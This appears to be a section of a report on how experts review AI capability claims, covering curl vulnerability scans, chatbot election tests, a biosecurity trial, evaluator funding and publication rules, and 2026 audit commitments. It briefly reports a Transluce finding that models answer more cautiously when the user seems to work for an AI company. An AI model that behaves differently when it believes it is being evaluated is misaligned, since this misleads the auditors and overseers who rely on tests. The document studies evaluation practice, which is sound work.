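Stenberg's later reports complicate his May verdict. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that the company's new scanning service, OSS-Scanner, had helped to find. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) called it one of curl's worst in a long time. Under the right conditions, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. His team rated its severity high, a level curl had assigned only twice since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

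The report included a complete, working demonstration of the attack. Stenberg still thought a real attack was unlikely to succeed and much more likely to cause a crash, because the upload had to be about the right size and the computer's memory had to be arranged in a particular way. An exploit can work in a demonstration and still be of little use to a criminal. Anthropic didn't name the model behind the scanner, and it had released newer ones by then, so the discovery isn't evidence about Mythos Preview in particular. But it shows that Anthropic's tools could find a serious flaw that years of testing and several other AI tools had missed.

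In November the same service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) published his team's judgements of them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, which can be compared with those from May.

| | Mythos Preview, May | OSS-Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed, all of low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Real, but only a bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |

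Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only five (11%) described a vulnerability. That second figure was low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. One report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with an average of about 43% of reports from all sources earlier in the year.

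By mid-November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year (Stenberg, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). The volume of reports, which come from many people and many tools, has become a problem. In October the project began asking people to report minor flaws in public so that more volunteers could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) described the change as a survival strategy for maintainers who were close to their limit.

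Anthropic had foreseen part of this in May, when it wrote in an update that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Maintainers had by then fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to more security professionals through a programme with three levels of access. In November, Stenberg wrote that curl might leave the scanning service if its findings remained so trivial.

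## Ways to organise expert review of capability claims

In most of the eight disputes, nobody had arranged the expert review in advance. Security specialists criticised the ransomware paper six months after its date, and AISLE tested its small models on corrected code only after a reader had found a problem. The *Nature* article on chatbot persuasion was an exception, because its referees got it changed before publication. Anyone who wants earlier corrections has to decide who will review a claim, when they start, what they may see, who pays them and who can stop them publishing.

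### Who takes part, and when

A review may need subject specialists to judge a model's answers and the realism of a test, statisticians to check the design, people skilled at eliciting a model's capabilities, and forecasters to predict the result beforehand. One kind of expert rarely makes up for the lack of another. For example, OpenAI's 2024 trial had expert graders, but its main weaknesses were statistical.

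In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role. A similar rule for capability claims would be to have a reviewer for each step between the model's output and the harm. A claim that a model gives correct virology advice would then need virologists, while a claim that it makes an attack more likely would also need people who have studied attackers.

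Reviewers who join before a study begins can change its design. Active Site consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security when designing its 2025 laboratory trial. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and a separate committee, which didn't know the assignments, decided who had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis. Reviewers who join after publication can only reanalyse what the researchers recorded, though they have the advantage that the researchers didn't choose them.

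### Election officials and the wrong version of the chatbot

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together about 40 election officials, journalists and AI experts. They were concerned with harm from wrong answers rather than from a dangerous skill. They used a purpose-built portal to put voters' questions to five leading models, as described in *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024). The experts judged more than half of the 130 answers inaccurate.

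GPT-4 told testers that voters in Texas could wear a MAGA hat to the polls, although the state bans campaign clothing there, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* Four of the five models tested wrongly said that people in Nevada could not register to vote in the weeks before Election Day. Nevada's Secretary of State, Francisco Aguilar, was one of the testers (Fortune, 2024) and was especially well placed to spot that mistake.

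The companies objected that the portal used developer access, which other firms use to build a model into their own software. Voters use a finished product, which may add web search or extra instructions. The companies also said their platforms refer users to official sources, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Scary’: Officials concerned for role AI can play in elections*.

This is a fair objection to treating "more than half" as the error rate that voters face, but it doesn't show that the finished products were better. In March, the journalists put the same questions to the same models and found no improvement (Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*). In November, they tested consumer products on five pieces of known misinformation (Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?*). Perplexity clearly debunked all five, Copilot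 and Meta AI four each, and ChatGPT none, although Copilot ran on the same technology as ChatGPT. So the product around a model does affect the answers, as the companies had argued, but it can make them worse as well as better.

States United's *AI and Elections* later tested the companies' claim about official sources more directly, using a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and a Google account with a history of visits to election-sceptic pages. It found that these services did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. The companies would have had much less to object to if the 2024 testers had tried their questions on the consumer products as well as through developer access.

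### A trial slower than the models it tested

Luca Righetti's account of the Active Site trial for METR shows why the results of careful tests often come late. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The results were published in February 2026, six months after the last session, whereas companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

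Righetti proposes that companies keep running benchmarks on each model and hold trials perhaps twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean, rather than wait for a trial before every release. If novices gained little from a model with a certain virology score, a new model with a similar score would probably be no more worrying. A much higher score would be a reason to run another trial. This works only if a company can reverse its decision. It can tighten the safeguards on a model that it runs itself, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

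Each trial gives only one rough measurement for interpreting the benchmarks. The 2025 trial's margin of error spanned about 17 percentage points, too wide to show how much a few more points on a benchmark matter. A trial with 600 people would be more precise. It would cost about $7.5 million at the same rate per person, but less in practice because most of the costs are fixed.

Righetti considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Models often outperform experts on a new benchmark within months, after which it offers much less reassurance. The price of a trial is therefore reasonable, but only one has been completed on this scale, so a twice-yearly schedule is still a long way off.

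### Who pays, and who can stop publication

Active Site's funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, and from two foundations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Before publication, the ten-member advisory board assessed the ethical risks and gave its approval. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on parts of the trial's design but had no authority over the design or how the trial was run.

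Such a board made sense because a study of how people make viruses might reveal something dangerous. But the board could also have used its power to withhold embarrassing results, and the Forum's members had an interest in how their models performed. Public registration reduced this risk because outsiders knew that the trial existed and what main outcome it would measure, so they would have noticed if no result had appeared. A stronger arrangement would keep funders off the board and let it consider only whether publication is hazardous.

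SecureBio, which tests models for companies before release, has published rules on funding and publication. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result, and its public reports disclose the funding. Companies see a report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio says whether any redactions affect its conclusions, and it publishes its own report or statement so that readers don't depend on the company's summary. It also keeps some test questions private. A model that does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones may have been trained on the shared ones.

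Several of these rules come from a standard that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators can ignore rules they set themselves, but these are specific enough for an outsider to notice some breaches.

METR tried a similar arrangement on a larger scale in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models produce while working towards an answer (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. For the public report, the companies decided which confidential evidence could appear but had no editorial control over it (METR, 2026). The exercise concerned AI agents that might cause harm inside the companies rather than models that might help attackers, but the same procedure could work for either.

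In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Chiodo agreed that auditors need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he feared that auditors who were given a desk and invited to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people they had befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Scheduled interviews and regular changes of auditor would reduce this problem, but the auditors would know less about the company.

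They also disliked Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought that reserving any right to redact had "already lost the game in terms of safety". That objection goes too far for biology, where an unredacted report could help an attacker. It is much stronger against redacting "proprietary" information, since a company could apply that label to almost any test result.

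Even with full access, an auditor may not see how a model normally behaves. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The average effects were small, but they give auditors a reason to disguise some tests as ordinary use.

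### What a reporting standard can fix

Many disputes began because a report left out information readers needed. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts, is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. A report that follows it identifies the threat the test concerns, gives an example question, describes how the model's capabilities were elicited, compares the model with people or another reference point, and states what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

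In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three company reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully. For another eight, at least one report met it partly but none met it fully. No report met the remaining seven. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most five of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, including those it met only partly. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

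A missing detail about how a test was run can mislead readers. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so o3 appeared to be no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single answer. On SecureBio's harder version, in which the model must pick every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

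Reed and colleagues can't show whether STREAM improves reporting, because all three reports appeared before it did. They also helped write the standard they were applying, though they sent their scores to the companies for comment. Someone would have to score later reports in the same way to find out whether companies have changed how they report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting makes some of the same recommendations, such as giving an example question with the hazardous parts removed, so the industry accepts at least part of the idea.

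STREAM covers only reporting, so a company could also follow the checklist perfectly and still run a bad test. The better argument for it is that experts in these disputes needed published details to check the claims. Critics could check OpenAI's statistics and the ransomware figure because the details were in the reports, but nobody could repeat RAND's 2024 study without knowing which models it had used.

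### Predictions and tests agreed in advance

Experts can record their predictions before a study's results are known, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. Righetti found the forecasts for the Active Site trial a very useful reference point, though one trial can't show whether forecasts usually make a result more informative.

Forecasts can also improve a study if researchers collect them early enough. Active Site chose its group size of about 75 from the success rates in its pilot work. The same calculation gives about 115 people per group for the forecasters' median rates, and about 280 for the superforecasters'. Planning around the lowest credible forecast would have made the trial much more expensive, but also much less likely to end with so few successes. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science too, so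 even these groups might have been too small.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it with Matthew Killingsworth. Kahneman had found that everyday happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023 they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people.

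The method works less well when no available test could help resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. After eight weeks of discussion, neither side had changed its views much. Much of their disagreement was about the distant future, so no result they could expect within a few years would settle it.

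The argument over tacit knowledge looks more suitable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her opponents disagree about how far a model can replace an experienced colleague. A trial could measure this by giving one group of novices only the internet, another the internet and a model, and a third an expert to consult by video. If the expert raised success by 20 percentage points and the model by 15, the sceptics would have to concede a good deal, as would their opponents if the model added only two. Both sides would need to agree on the task and the size of the trial beforehand, so that the losing side could not blame an easy task or a small sample.

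### When the details are dangerous

A report on biological weapons can't include everything a critic would need to check it, because some of the details are hazardous. STREAM proposes that the company leave those details out, show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report, though the choice of body matters considerably.

| Who checks | What they can examine | What the public gets | Main weakness |
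|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with security clearance | Hazardous results and secret intelligence about attackers | Often only a verdict, or nothing | Few people qualify, and outside critics can't test their reasoning |
| A government institute | Unreleased models, if companies agree | The institute's own report | It depends on political support and on the companies |
| Readers of a redacted report | The method and the results that remain | The same | They can't tell how much the missing parts matter |

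Reviewers with security clearances can compare a claim with what governments know about real attackers. But the public learns nothing from them when they stay silent, as they did about Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 spying campaign. Requiring clearances would also exclude some useful critics, such as the pseudonymous author who objected to the 2023 virus studies.

Government institutes can publish more. The UK institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, stated the limits of its tests so that readers could judge the tests. But an institute needs staff and access. In 2024 Walsh pointed out that OpenAI's lowest salaries for some safety jobs exceeded the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale. Policy can also change quickly. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, then signed an order in June 2026 that created a voluntary government review of frontier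 models before release, according to PPC Land (2026).

Redacted reports let the most people check for mistakes, so they are the best starting point when the method is harmless. They are more trustworthy if an outside body has read the full version and says whether the redacted parts would change the conclusion, as SecureBio and METR do.

Security concerns can also explain only some of the missing information. Reed and colleagues thought these concerns might have discouraged companies from publishing example questions or full details of elicitation. But no report fully explained what results would have led to a different conclusion, and a company can usually do that without helping an attacker. Companies can usually publish the number of participants, the baseline and the margin of error safely too, and many of the disputes were about these details.

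Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing something harmless. Active Site's participants made a virus that can't cause disease, and the other tasks used unrelated materials, so nobody practised a complete dangerous procedure. The team could therefore publish its success criteria, analysis plan and code. But readers must then decide how much a harmless task reveals about a dangerous one, which again requires subject specialists.

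### Outside auditing in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

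- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

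The accord may also do little to settle disputes like the eight described here. The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). That concerns what a model does on its own, so an auditor could confirm that such controls exist without asking whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, or whether the company's study of that question had a large enough sample.

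There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, and two people in the auditing business have complained about this. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, asked who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Another auditor argued for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both would probably benefit from rules that favour established firms, but they are right that a company free to choose any auditor can choose an undemanding one.

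Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some specialist evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic AI risks. As with the funding of the 2023 virus studies, such ties don't show that an evaluator's work is wrong. But an evaluator whom much of the audience distrusts won't settle many arguments, which is a practical reason to include reviewers with different views.

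Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the US financial industry's self-regulator. A shared body could pay for trials that no single company wants to fund, and no company could replace it with a more lenient auditor. It would still depend on the industry as a whole, so it would need its own right to publish.

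Some outside review already takes place. In September and October 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. That review covered misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions. A firm that normally audits security controls could check whether a company ran the biological tests it promised, but would need virologists and statisticians to judge what the results meant.
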